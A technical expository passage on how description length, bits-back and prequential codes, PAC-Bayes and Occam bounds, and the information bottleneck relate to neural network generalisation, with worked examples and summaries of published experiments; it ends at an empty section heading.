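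The second possibility is real because the identity holds for any choice of prior. With a prior of N(0, 10²), the weight in the example above takes 5.9 bits to send instead of 3.07, and with a prior that happens to equal q it takes none. Hinton and van Camp let the data shape the prior, a mixture of five normal distributions, and didn't count the bits needed to send it. This freedom is the main difference from physics, where using the wrong energies for a magnetic particle leads to a wrong prediction of its heat capacity. A poorly chosen prior only makes the message longer, and nobody can tell from the length alone whether the network is complicated or the code is bad.

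### Sending labels and letting the receiver train

A prequential code transmits the labels without describing the network's weights. The sender transmits the first block of labels with no model. The sender and receiver then train the same network on that block, starting from the same initial weights and random seed, and the sender uses the trained network to code the second block. They train again on both blocks before the third is sent, and continue this way until the receiver has all the labels and the trained network.

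For the coin, suppose both people start from a prior that makes all biases equally likely and predict each toss from the tosses so far. The probability of heads is then the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. If seven heads are followed by a tail, the heads have probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 7/8, and the tail has probability 1/9. Their product is 1/72, so the message takes 6.17 bits. This is the Bayesian free energy of the eight tosses, and any other order gives the same total. Bayesian free energy is therefore a Bayesian learner's total prediction error over the sequence. This equality does not hold for a network that predicts from one set of weights.

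*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares these codes on two standard labelled image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Code | MNIST, 60,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels listed without a model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
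| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational (bits-back) | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The two-part codes fail completely, since even a compressed network takes more bits to send than the labels themselves. Surprisingly, the variational code for the digits was more than five times as long as a code whose length nobody had optimised, even though training the variational code means minimising its length. The networks that gave the shortest variational messages also predicted poorly, classifying 66.5% of new photographs correctly, compared with 93.3% for the best prequential network.

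A variational code is longer than the Bayesian free energy by the relative entropy between q and the true posterior, which leaves two possible explanations. One is that q matched the posterior poorly, either because training had not found the best q or because independent normal distributions cannot resemble the posterior. The other is that the Bayesian free energy itself exceeds the prequential length. Blier and Ollivier left the question open, but they doubted that the prior was the cause because they had tried several with similar results.

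Classical theory does not predict such large gaps. For well-behaved models with d weights and n examples, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all use about (d/2) log₂ n bits for the model. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, that is 7.8 million bits, about 170 times the length of the whole prequential message for CIFAR-10. But the theory assumes that different weights always give different predictions, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out that this is false for neural networks.

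### The network's share of the message

A prequential message contains the network and the labels together, so it isn't obvious how many of the bits describe the network. Blier and Ollivier suggested subtracting the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the final network. For the coin, this leaves 6.17 − 4.35 = 1.82 bits. On a plot of loss during training, the difference is the area between the curve and its final level. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses that area as a quick estimate of how much structure a network has extracted from its data.

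Until recently, it was unclear whether the difference was the length of anything. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, on average, it is at least the net bits-back code length of the trained weights, under a code built for the distribution of weights that training would produce as the labels vary. (The paper also derives bounds on error on new data.) The proof assumes that the network gives its training labels at least as much probability as someone could infer for them from the weights. Ordinary training probably violates this assumption a little. Changing one label usually changes some digit of some weight, so the labels can be inferred from the exact weights with certainty, while the network's own predictions are never quite certain. The resulting error cannot exceed the total training loss, so it is small for networks that fit their data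 closely. Among 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, three that fitted badly had a negative difference, which cannot be a length.

The prequential code has a bigger drawback for language models, because it must reproduce the training text exactly, including the parts no model could predict. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by not transmitting the exact text. A student model generates candidate passages from a random seed that the sender and receiver share. The sender uses a teacher model, trained on real text, to pick one passage and transmits only its number in the list. Sender and receiver both train the student on that passage, then repeat the process. If the sender picks in the right way, each choice takes only slightly more bits than the relative entropy between teacher and student, and almost none where the two agree. As in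 bits-back coding, this saves bits because the receiver needs a typical sample from the right distribution, and any such sample will do.

With models of 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens (words, characters or pixels, depending on the data), this code was ten to a hundred times shorter per token than the prequential one. The prequential code was longer than a list of the weights at 32 bits each. The new code also used fewer bits to describe a larger model than a smaller one with the same loss. However, it describes the student, not the teacher. Choosing the passages can also take time exponential in the relative entropy, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the message without sending it.

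### A prior that is never much worse than any other

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) use the freedom to choose the prior to look for one that is good for every dataset. If the model part of a two-part code is as long as the shortest program that computes the same predictions, no other two-part code can be shorter by more than a constant that does not depend on the data. Nobody can compute this ideal code, and no finite network can run every program, but Shaw and colleagues prove that Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can approach it. As the number of layers and the length of the input grow, the shortest message under a suitable prior comes within a constant of the ideal length.

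The proof builds a Transformer that acts as an interpreter for a simple general-purpose computer. A row of adjustable weights before the input, each +1 or −1, encodes the program. In the version that ordinary gradient methods can train, the prior on these weights has two narrow peaks, at +1 and −1, so each bit of the program adds exactly one bit of relative entropy. Weights beyond the end of the program keep their prior distribution and, by the bits-back argument, add nothing to the code length. The interpreter adds a fixed number of bits.

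The theorem does not specify the size of the constant, and it concerns the shortest message that exists, which training may not find. Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They trained on 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits and tested on strings of 21 to 40. When they set the initial weights by hand to a known solution, the weights took 870 bits to encode and the network classified every long string correctly. When they started from random weights with the same objective, the network also fitted the training data perfectly, but its weights took 2.8 million bits to encode, 28 times as many as listing the labels. It classified 60.4% of the long strings correctly, compared with 56.4% for ordinary training.

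To find out why, they trained a much smaller network to copy four binary digits. A solution set by hand needed 99 bits in total, while the best solution that training found from a random start needed 337. The learned prior had collapsed into a single broad peak, while the prior in the hand-set solution had several narrow ones. When the full code length of the weights was counted from the start of training, the weights ended up holding less than 3 bits and the network did little better than guessing, much like Hinton and van Camp's in 1993. Hinton and van Camp's network did have the shortest message under their code, but here a far shorter message existed and training failed to find it.

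## Whether a short description guarantees good predictions on new data

In the parity experiment of Shaw and colleagues, the network with the shorter description also did far better on new strings. One experiment doesn't establish that short descriptions lead to good predictions, but a theorem, provable in a few lines, connects the two when the new data come from the same source as the training data.

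### An error guarantee from code length

Let R be a model's error rate on new data and R̂ its error rate on n training examples, all of which come independently from the same source. If someone chooses the model before seeing the data, R̂ is unlikely to be much lower than R. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance of a difference larger than ε:

Pr(R − R̂ > ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

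But training chooses the model after seeing the data, and among many candidates some will fit well by luck. The solution is to give each model its own margin. First, fix a code for the models in which no codeword is the beginning of another. The codeword lengths L(h) of any such code, in bits, satisfy Σ 2^(−L(h)) ≤ 1. Then choose a small probability of failure δ, and set each model's margin so that its chance of exceeding the margin is at most δ × 2^(−L(h)):

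e^(−2nε²) = δ 2^(−L(h)), which gives ε = √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The chance that any model at all exceeds its margin is no larger than the sum of these separate chances, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

This is the Occam bound. It holds for all the models at once, so it holds for the one that training finds, whatever the training method.

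In the biased coin example, the two models are "always guess heads" and "always guess tails", each has a one-bit codeword, and δ is 0.05. After seven heads in eight tosses, guessing heads has a training error of 12.5%. The bound guarantees an error of at most 61% on new tosses, which is worse than guessing at random, although the true error is 25%. With 800 tosses, the margin above the training error shrinks to 4.8 percentage points. In general, the margin exceeds 100 percentage points once the description is longer than about 2.9 bits per training example, and the guarantee is then vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. For 50,000 labelled photographs, this limit is about 144,000 bits, while a model with a million 32-bit weights needs 32 million bits for its weights.

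The proof doesn't assume that the world is simple, or even that models with short codewords are simple. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that theorems of learning theory favour small sets of models, not simple individual ones. At most 2^L models can have codewords of L bits, so a model with a short codeword belongs to a small set chosen in advance. The theorem still holds if a straight line and a wildly irregular curve swap codewords. The swap does change the chance that a model with a short codeword will fit real data, but no theorem about codes can determine that chance.

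### The free energy in the bound

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this result from single models to distributions over weights. Let P be a prior that does not depend on the training data and Q any other distribution, and let R(Q) and R̂(Q) be the average error rates of networks with weights drawn from Q. A version that Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use is

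R(Q) ≤ [1 − e^(−(λR̂(Q) + D(Q‖P) + c)/n)] / (1 − e^(−λ/n))

where c = ln[(2 + √(2n))/δ]. With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds for every Q and every positive λ. The relative entropy D(Q‖P) has replaced the codeword length. It is the same term as in the variational free energy, and by the bits-back argument it is the net length of a message that sends the weights.

Since 1 − e^(−x) is never larger than x, a slightly weaker bound follows that is linear in the error and the relative entropy:

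R(Q) ≤ [λR̂(Q) + D(Q‖P) + c] / [n(1 − e^(−λ/n))]

For a given λ, the best Q is the one that minimises λR̂(Q) + D(Q‖P). By the same steps as for the magnetic particle, this sum equals D(Q‖Q\*) − ln Z, whereQ\*(w) = P(w) e^(−λR̂(w)) / Z

The minimum is therefore at Q = Q\*, a Boltzmann distribution in which the training error is the energy, 1/λ corresponds to kT, and the prior determines how much each setting of the weights counts. Olivier Catoni's 2007 monograph on these bounds has the subtitle "the thermodynamics of statistical learning".

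The link is a theorem that holds under assumptions, and the analyst is free to set its temperature by picking whichever λ makes the guarantee tightest. Q\* would be the Bayesian posterior if the loss were the code length −ln p and λ were equal to n, but the theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, and a code length has no upper limit.

Suppose a distribution over networks has an average training error of 3% on 60,000 examples and a relative entropy of 5,000 nats from the prior. With δ = 0.05, c is 8.8 and the best λ is about 1.8n. The error on new data is at most 15.4%. The linear form gives 16.5%, and the Occam bound for a single model with a description of the same length, about 7,200 bits, gives 23%. A relative entropy of 5,000 nats is enough for about 2,350 weights like the one in the bits-back example, plus any number of weights that keep their prior distribution.

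To find out only how good a network is, it is better to test it on examples held out from training. With 10,000 of them, the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points, however long the network's description is. PAC-Bayes bounds are interesting because they relate the error to how much information the network has taken from its data. They also leave all the data available for training, which helps when labels are scarce.

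### Networks that fit random labels

Older guarantees gave the same margin to every network of a given architecture, based on how many different labellings the architecture could fit. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) showed why this could not work. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard set of photographs with random ones and trained ordinary networks with unchanged settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, their error on new photographs was close to 90%, the level of random guessing. The same kinds of network predict well when trained on the true labels, so a margin that covers every network of a given architecture cannot be small. Switching off the usual safeguards against overfitting, such as weight decay, made predictions on the true labels only slightly worse.

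The Occam bound avoids this difficulty because it gives different margins to different networks. The 50,000 random labels of CIFAR-10 contain 166,000 bits. Anyone with the photographs and a network that fits these labels can recover the labels, so the network's description almost certainly can't be much shorter than 166,000 bits under any code. Its margin is at least √(½ ln 10), or 107%, however many examples there are, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. The true labels fit into Blier and Ollivier's prequential message of 45,300 bits, so a network that has learned them may well have a short description.

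This answer doesn't cover noisy data. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, if even the best possible model is wrong on a share q of new examples, a network with no training error has a generalisation gap of at least q. The code-length bounds can't guarantee an error even as low as q. Suppose someone flips one in ten yes-or-no labels at random. A network that fits all of them must contain at least 0.47 bits of noise per example, so the PAC-Bayes bound can't guarantee an error below 28%, although the best possible error is 10%. A bound of this form can't explain why some models fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well, which researchers call benign interpolation.

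### From vacuous bounds to informative ones

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed informative bounds for image networks with many more weights than training examples, by giving the weights a distribution instead of exact values. A year later, Wenda Zhou and colleagues used compression to get such bounds for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Bounds for language models were harder to get, partly because the words of a text are not independent. The first ones, by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues in 2024, treated each document as one example. Modern models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, and a guarantee required more than hundredfold compression, which ruined the models.

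Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, counted single tokens instead. Their bound concerns the average loss if each token of the training text were drawn afresh while the words before it stayed the same. They also mix a small share of uniform guessing into each prediction, which caps the loss. The largest term in their limit on the gap between this average loss and the training loss is C ln V, where C is the model's description length in nats per training token and V is the number of possible tokens. In a typical case, with one weight for every 20 tokens and 3 bits per weight, C is about 0.1 and the limit on the gap is 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the guaranteed loss is at most about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. A loss of 3.8 is equivalent to choosing among 45 equally likely tokens instead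 of 50,000. The guarantee is informative, but it allows a far larger gap than researchers observe.

Rounding the weights has a limit. Labs usually increase the number of weights and the number of tokens together, so at a fixed number of bits per weight, C stays the same as models grow. The code of Qiu and colleagues, in which a teacher model picks passages that a student has generated, does not have this limit. For models of up to a billion weights, they found that the code length per weight fell as a power of the model's size. Their bounds were tighter than those from a hypothetical 4-bit rounding that loses no accuracy. For a model with 247 million weights trained on text character by character, the guaranteed gap was 0.26 nats. This isn't directly comparable with 1.8 nats per token, because random guessing among 96 possible characters loses only 4.6 nats, but it is also smaller as a share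 of the guessing loss. The bound also reproduced the effect of repeating data. When a model went through the same 100 million tokens many times, its training loss kept falling, but its description grew faster, and the guarantee was best after about one pass.

The tightest guarantees in percentage terms are for fine-tuning, where a trained model receives a small correction for a new task. Only the correction needs a description, because the original model is fixed beforehand. Lamb and colleagues studied models that judge whether another model's output is safe. They compressed the correction for one model with 8 billion weights to 80 bits, the size of ten letters of plain text. By the Occam bound, 80 bits add 1 percentage point to the guaranteed error with 300,567 examples, the size of their largest dataset, and 19 points with 792, the size of their smallest. On the largest dataset, their guarantees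 ranged from 16.9% to 22.6% error across five models.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, computed a similar bound for a model with 4 billion weights, trained by trial and error to solve mathematics and programming problems, answer general-knowledge questions and write database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below the accuracy they measured and 9–51% above that of the original model. They trained a large correction to the original model, then trained a much smaller one to imitate it, which worked better than training the small one directly. The bound still holds because it depends on the final description, not on how that description was found.

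These results don't explain most of the safety judge's ability, which comes almost entirely from its 8 billion original weights. The bound leaves those weights out of the description length. The guarantee shows that 80 bits of adjustment did not overfit, but not why the original model was good enough to need only 80 bits. It also requires that nobody used the examples to train the original model, which is hard to check when the examples are public.

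### How the description changes during training and with more data

Small networks that learn arithmetic sometimes memorise their training examples first and generalise only much later, a pattern known as grokking. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured description length throughout this process. They trained networks to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the 12,769 possible problems. To find a short description, they simplified and rounded the weights as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor. The compressed weights were 30 to 40 times smaller than the file compressor alone could make them.

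When the training objective penalised complexity, a network's description grew while the network memorised its examples, then shrank as it began to answer new sums correctly. Networks trained without this penalty memorised their examples, stayed complex and never generalised. The penalty may have caused both the shorter description and the better predictions, so the experiment doesn't show that one led to the other. The theorem doesn't help either, because all the bounds that DeMoss and colleagues calculated were vacuous. With about 2,550 training examples, an informative bound would need a description of less than a kilobyte.

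The method came from physics. Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette had simulated two liquids mixing and found that the compressed size of a blurred picture of the liquids first rises and then falls, while entropy keeps increasing. DeMoss and colleagues replaced the blurring with simplification of the weights, which gave them a new measurement for networks, and found a similar curve. Unlike the liquids, which become simple again on their own as they mix, the networks did so only under a penalty.

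*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to predict which features of the data a network will rely on. Under a two-part code, the message length is the number of bits needed to describe a rule plus the extra bits needed for every example it predicts imperfectly. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 extra bits per image, and a rule based on shape takes 2,100 bits and 0.1 extra bits per image. The colour rule gives the shorter message up to 5,000 images, and the shape rule does after that. A third rule that takes 10,100 bits to describe and 0.02 extra bits per image would give the shortest message beyond 100,000 images.

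They tested this with handwritten digits that a network had to sort into small and large. Each image also had a colour that was loosely related to the answer and a watermark from a set of patterns that the network could memorise. Colour and watermark depended on where the image supposedly came from, so only the shape would remain reliable elsewhere. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape. In a second set of experiments, networks moved from shape to watermarks as the data grew, and they needed more data to switch when there were more patterns to memorise. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change.

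This prediction could have failed, but it is less independent than it looks, because Marty and colleagues were partly predicting one set of learning curves from another. They estimated how many bits a rule takes by measuring how quickly a network learned it when no other feature was useful.

### Where the inference breaks down

The first weak point is the prior. When a model learns from few examples, the choice of prior can decide whether there is any guarantee at all, as *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes for prompts, the written instructions given to language models. Suppose someone tries many prompts on 100 test questions and keeps the best, which is 20 tokens long. If all 50,000 tokens are equally likely under the prior, the prompt takes 312 bits and the margin is 105%, which guarantees nothing. If the prior instead comes from a language model that has not seen the questions,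 and the prompt reads naturally enough to take 3 bits per token, the same prompt with the same accuracy has a margin of 47%. The proof holds only if the prior is chosen before anyone sees which prompt won.

The guarantee also does not hold when the source of the data changes. In the digit experiment, a network that relies on colour has a short description and predicts well on new images from the same sources, as the theorem predicts, but it fails when the colours change. Training on more data from the old sources stops the network from relying on colour. With enough of that data, however, it relies on watermarks instead, which are just as unreliable on images from other sources. Zhu and colleagues can extend their guarantee to a new domain only with labelled examples from that domain. The formula then no longer includes the description length, and the guarantee reduces to an ordinary test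 on held-out data.

A network can predict well even when nobody knows a short description of it. Replacing the last digits of every weight with random ones makes the exact weights harder to compress but hardly changes the predictions. The number of weights is also a poor guide to how well a network predicts. For linear models and the related kernel methods, *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proved that a suitable description length depends on the structure of the inputs and the strength of the signal as well as on the parameter count. Failing to find a short description proves little, because no algorithm can certify that a string has none.

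The safety judges with a standard correction of 0.8 to 28 million bits were guaranteed only an error of at most 100% on the largest dataset. Yet their error rate on new examples was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower than that of the judges with the tiny corrections.

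## The information bottleneck and the two meanings of compression

The bounds in the previous section depend on how much information a network's weights retain about the training data. A network can also compress each input it processes by discarding part of it. For example, a network that sorts digits into small and large needs a digit's shape but not its colour. Naftali Tishby, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University, argued that this second kind of compression explains why deep networks predict well. It concerns what the layers retain about one input, whereas description length concerns what the weights retain about the whole training set.

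### Keeping only what predicts the label

The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits that knowing one saves in reporting the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average code length for X when the receiver already knows Y. The suit of a playing card takes 2 bits to report, or 1 bit to someone who knows its colour, so suit and colour share 1 bit.

Let X be an input, Y its label and T a representation of the input, such as the activity of one layer of a network. In 1999 Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed choosing the representation that minimises

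I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

This is the information bottleneck. The first term penalizes each bit kept about the input, and the second rewards each bit about the label, with weight β. If the input is a card's suit and the label is its colour, four possible records compare as follows.

| What the record keeps | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The colour | 1 | 1 | −1 |
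| Whether the suit is hearts or spades | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The colour is the best of these records whenever β is above 1. Below 1, it is better to keep nothing.

In general the best representation is random, and the probability of representing x by t is

p(t|x) = p(t) e^(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))) / Z(x)

This has the form of a Boltzmann distribution. The energy is the extra code length for the label when predicting it from t instead of x, and β plays the part of 1/kT. At β = 5, a representation that adds one nat of code length is 148 times less likely than an equally common one that adds none. The match is algebraic, and β is a trade-off weight that the analyst sets.

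### Fitting first and compressing later

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured both terms during training in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). Their networks had up to seven hidden layers and learned a yes-or-no rule about patterns of 12 binary digits. There are only 4,096 such patterns, so they could run all of them through the network and count the outputs. They divided each neuron's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical. They repeated this for 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples.

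For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of passes that followed, they lost information about the input. During this second phase, networks trained on 85% of the patterns mostly kept or gained label information, while those trained on only 5% lost it. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression of the input was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

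They explained this with statistical physics. After about 350 passes, the average gradient had become small compared with its variation between batches. They argued that the weights then diffuse at random among settings with low training error, until their distribution has the largest entropy that this error allows, and that the layers lose irrelevant details as a result. The time diffusion takes grows exponentially with the amount of compression, so dividing the compression between layers should speed it up. If compressing by 6 nats takes e⁶ (about 403) units of time, three layers that compress by 2 nats each need only 3e² (about 22). Networks with six hidden layers reached the full label information within 400 passes, while networks with one hidden layer had not reached it after 10,000.

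### What changed when the neurons changed

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the result and then changed the activation function, which converts a neuron's total input into its output. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. Most modern networks use ReLU or a variant of it. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, the hidden layers' information about the input rose throughout training. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU when information was estimated in a different way.

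A single neuron shows why. Suppose its input x is drawn from N(0, 1), its output is tanh(wx), and 30 bins cover the range from −1 to 1. With a weight w of 0.1, most outputs fall in the middle bins, and the binned output has 2.6 bits of information about x. With a weight of 1, the outputs spread over all the bins, and the information rises to 4.9 bits. With a weight of 100, nearly every output falls in the first or last bin, and only 1.2 bits remain. Weights usually grow during training, so a tanh neuron first seems to gain information and then to lose it. A ReLU neuron has no upper limit near which its outputs could collect.

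Saxe and colleagues also tested the other two parts of the theory. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every step used the full training set, which removes the noise that was supposed to drive the compression. Linear networks predicted well without compressing, and tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while they overfitted. The diffusion argument also had a gap, because a maximum-entropy distribution of weights describes how weights vary between training runs and doesn't guarantee that the layers of any one network will discard as much information about the input as possible.

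They did find a more limited kind of forgetting. When 70 of a linear network's 100 inputs were pure noise, the network's information about those 70 eventually fell, but this happened while it was learning the other 30, not in a later phase. Its total information about the input did not fall.

Defenders of the theory tried to estimate the information more accurately. Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues reported in 2019 that bins adapted to each layer's activity reveal compression in some networks without tanh. They also found that the amount of compression varied a lot with the starting weights, and that only compression in the last layer was associated with better predictions. Saxe and colleagues maintain that the quality of the estimates is not the problem, because they had calculated the information in linear networks exactly after assuming a level of noise.

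### Why the true value never changes

An ordinary trained network adds no noise, so the input determines the activity of every layer. H(T|X) is then zero and I(X;T) equals H(T). If the inputs vary continuously and the layer's response is tanh-like, I(X;T) is infinite, because x can be recovered exactly from tanh(wx). A ReLU layer can have finite information for some distributions, since it maps many inputs to zero. If there are finitely many inputs and the layer responds differently to each, the information equals the entropy of the inputs. For the 4,096 patterns of the 2017 experiment, that is 12 bits throughout training.

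The curves that rise and fall therefore describe the network together with the bins or noise the analyst has added. They could still be useful measurements if robustness to noise goes with good predictions, but they depend on choices that do not affect what the network does. For example, multiplying one layer's weights by ten in a linear network and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but with added noise of a fixed size, it can raise the estimated information by as much as 3.3 bits per neuron.

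### A thermodynamics of bottlenecks

This problem disappears if the network's representations really are noisy. Alemi and Fischer make that assumption in *TherML*, and they count both kinds of compression. Leaving out a term for reconstructing the input, their objective is

R + γC + σS

In the objective R + γC + σS, the rate R is the extra code length for the representations under a reference code that ignores the inputs, C is the code length of the labels given the representations, and S is the relative entropy of the weights from their prior. Dropping S gives a practical version of the information bottleneck, with γ in the role of β. Dropping R and setting γ equal to σ gives the variational free energy from the bits-back argument, multiplied by σ. As in the PAC-Bayes bounds, the best distribution of weights is a Boltzmann distribution weighted by the prior, with R + γC as the energy and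 σ as the temperature.

The correspondence also yields versions of the Maxwell relations, which in physics connect seemingly unrelated quantities. For a gas, one of these relations states that the rate at which entropy rises with volume at fixed temperature equals the rate at which pressure rises with temperature at fixed volume. Physicists use it to calculate changes in entropy, which can't be measured directly, from pressure readings.

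To get the counterpart for learning, consider only the best achievable combinations of R, C and S. Along this surface small changes satisfy dR = −γ dC − σ dS. Now define F = R + σS. Then

dF = −γ dC + S dσ

so −γ is the slope of F as C changes, and S is its slope as σ changes. The order of differentiation does not matter, which gives

(change in S per unit of C, at fixed σ) = −(change in γ per unit of σ, at fixed C)

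Suppose that, at some level of label error, γ is 4.0 when σ is 1.0 and 4.3 when σ is 1.1. The right-hand side is then −3, so lowering the label error by 0.01 nats at fixed σ should increase the information the weights take in from the data by 0.03 nats. An experimenter could measure γ, which is a trade-off between two losses, and use it to predict S, which is much harder to measure in a large network.

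No one has yet tested a prediction from this approach. Alemi and Fischer trained a toy model with 184 parameters to illustrate their objectives, but did not measure either side of a Maxwell relation. The relation would hold for any smooth surface, regardless of how networks behave, so a measured violation would show only that training had stopped short of the best achievable combinations. That might be worth knowing, but physics would have contributed only the idea for the experiment.

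In the toy model, with a dataset of 50 examples, only the objectives that included S avoided overfitting. Limiting only the information in the representations did not prevent it.

### Adding a cost for the encoder

The same weakness defeated an attempt to prove that bottlenecks improve predictions. In 2019 Tishby's group conjectured that the generalisation gap is, with high probability, at most

√[(2^(I(X;T)) + log(2/δ)) / 2n]

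where n is the number of training examples and δ the allowed probability of failure. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, explain that this treats the encoder, the part of the network that turns inputs into representations, as if someone had fixed it before seeing the data. Hassan Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues had already found a counterexample in which the encoder memorises the training set.

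Suppose an encoder stores 50,000 training images with random yes-or-no labels. It outputs the stored label for each of these images and an arbitrary answer for any other image. Its output has at most 1 bit of information about the input, so it is as compressed as a useful representation can be. The conjecture would limit the gap between training and test accuracy to less than 1 percentage point, but the true gap is about 50 points.

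Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a bound that includes what the encoder has learned. Up to constants and slowly growing factors, the gap is at most

√[(I(X;T|Y) + I(encoder; training data)) / n]

The first term is the information the record keeps about the input that doesn't help predict the label. For the playing card, it is 1 bit if the record keeps the suit and zero if it keeps the colour. The second term is the mutual information between the encoder and the training data. For the table of random labels, it is at least 50,000 bits, or 1 bit per example, so the bound no longer guarantees a small gap. If the encoder was trained on unrelated data, the second term is zero, and a short record of each input is enough to guarantee a small gap. Kawaguchi and colleagues add that controlling these two terms is sufficient for a small gap but not necessary.

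Yang and colleagues then connected the second term to description length. If the weights have finite precision and L is the length of any code for them in which no codeword is the beginning of another,

I(encoder; training data) ≤ H(encoder) ≤ H(weights) ≤ average of L(weights)

The first step holds because the information a variable shares with another cannot exceed its own entropy. The second holds because the weights determine the encoder, and the third because no code has an average length below the entropy. So if the weights have a short description, the encoder carries little information about the data. The converse fails, because an encoder with random weights that never change during training has a long description but carries no information about the data. The inequality also puts no limit on I(X;T|Y), so it connects the two meanings of compression without making them the same.

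### Prequential regret

Few codes for weights are short enough to make this inequality useful, so Yang and colleagues used the prequential regret, which they could calculate from training itself. It is the difference, described earlier, between the length of the prequential message and the labels' code length under the final network. For networks that fit their labels closely, the regret is on average at least as large as the net code length of the weights. However, the two results concern different quantities. The regret covers the bits needed to send the weights to someone who already has the training images, while the encoder cost also includes whatever the weights reveal about those images.

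They tested whether the regret predicts the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10, using 540 networks: 20 runs for each combination of three depths, three strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes, on random subsets of 15,000 photographs. For the prequential message, they split each subset into up to 40 blocks of increasing size and kept training the same network from one block to the next. The table shows how each measure correlates with the gap in loss and the gap in percentage of errors. The first three rows are estimates that Kawaguchi and colleagues had published for the same grid of settings.

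| Quantity | Gap in loss | Gap in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the weights | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Superfluous information in the most compressed layer | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Sum of superfluous information and encoder cost, lowest layer | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Adding the encoder cost improved on the bottleneck term alone, as the repaired theorem would suggest, but not in every comparison. If the correlation uses only the networks' ranking, the superfluous information averaged over all layers does as well without the encoder cost as with it (0.85 against 0.84 for the gap in loss).

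On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues trained 99 networks on all 50,000 photographs, varying the depth, the weight decay or the share of neurons switched off at random during training. The correlations were again at least 0.9. They could not compare these correlations with the bottleneck measures, whose computation had not finished after 48 hours.

The correlation of 0.92 is less surprising than it looks, because the regret per example and the gap in loss are both a loss on unseen photographs minus the final training loss. For the regret, that loss is an average over blocks, each of which the network predicts before training on it. Because the blocks grow, the network predicts nearly half of the labels in the message after training on more than half of the photographs. The regret is therefore close to a held-out test within the training set. It is useful when there are no spare data, but its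 correlation with the gap is weak evidence that description length causes good predictions. A comparison with an ordinary test on a tenth of the training photographs would help to show whether description length matters or the regret is just acting as a held-out test, but Yang and colleagues did not include one. Their networks also all belonged to one family and classified small photographs.

The error guarantees derived from the regret do not strengthen the case, because both are vacuous for any network, even if the regret is zero. This is because the proof pools the training and test images and must count the bits needed to identify which ones were used for training. With 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, this takes about 39,000 bits. For a network with no training errors, about 13,000 bits are already enough to make the second guarantee vacuous.

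### Language models as lossy compression

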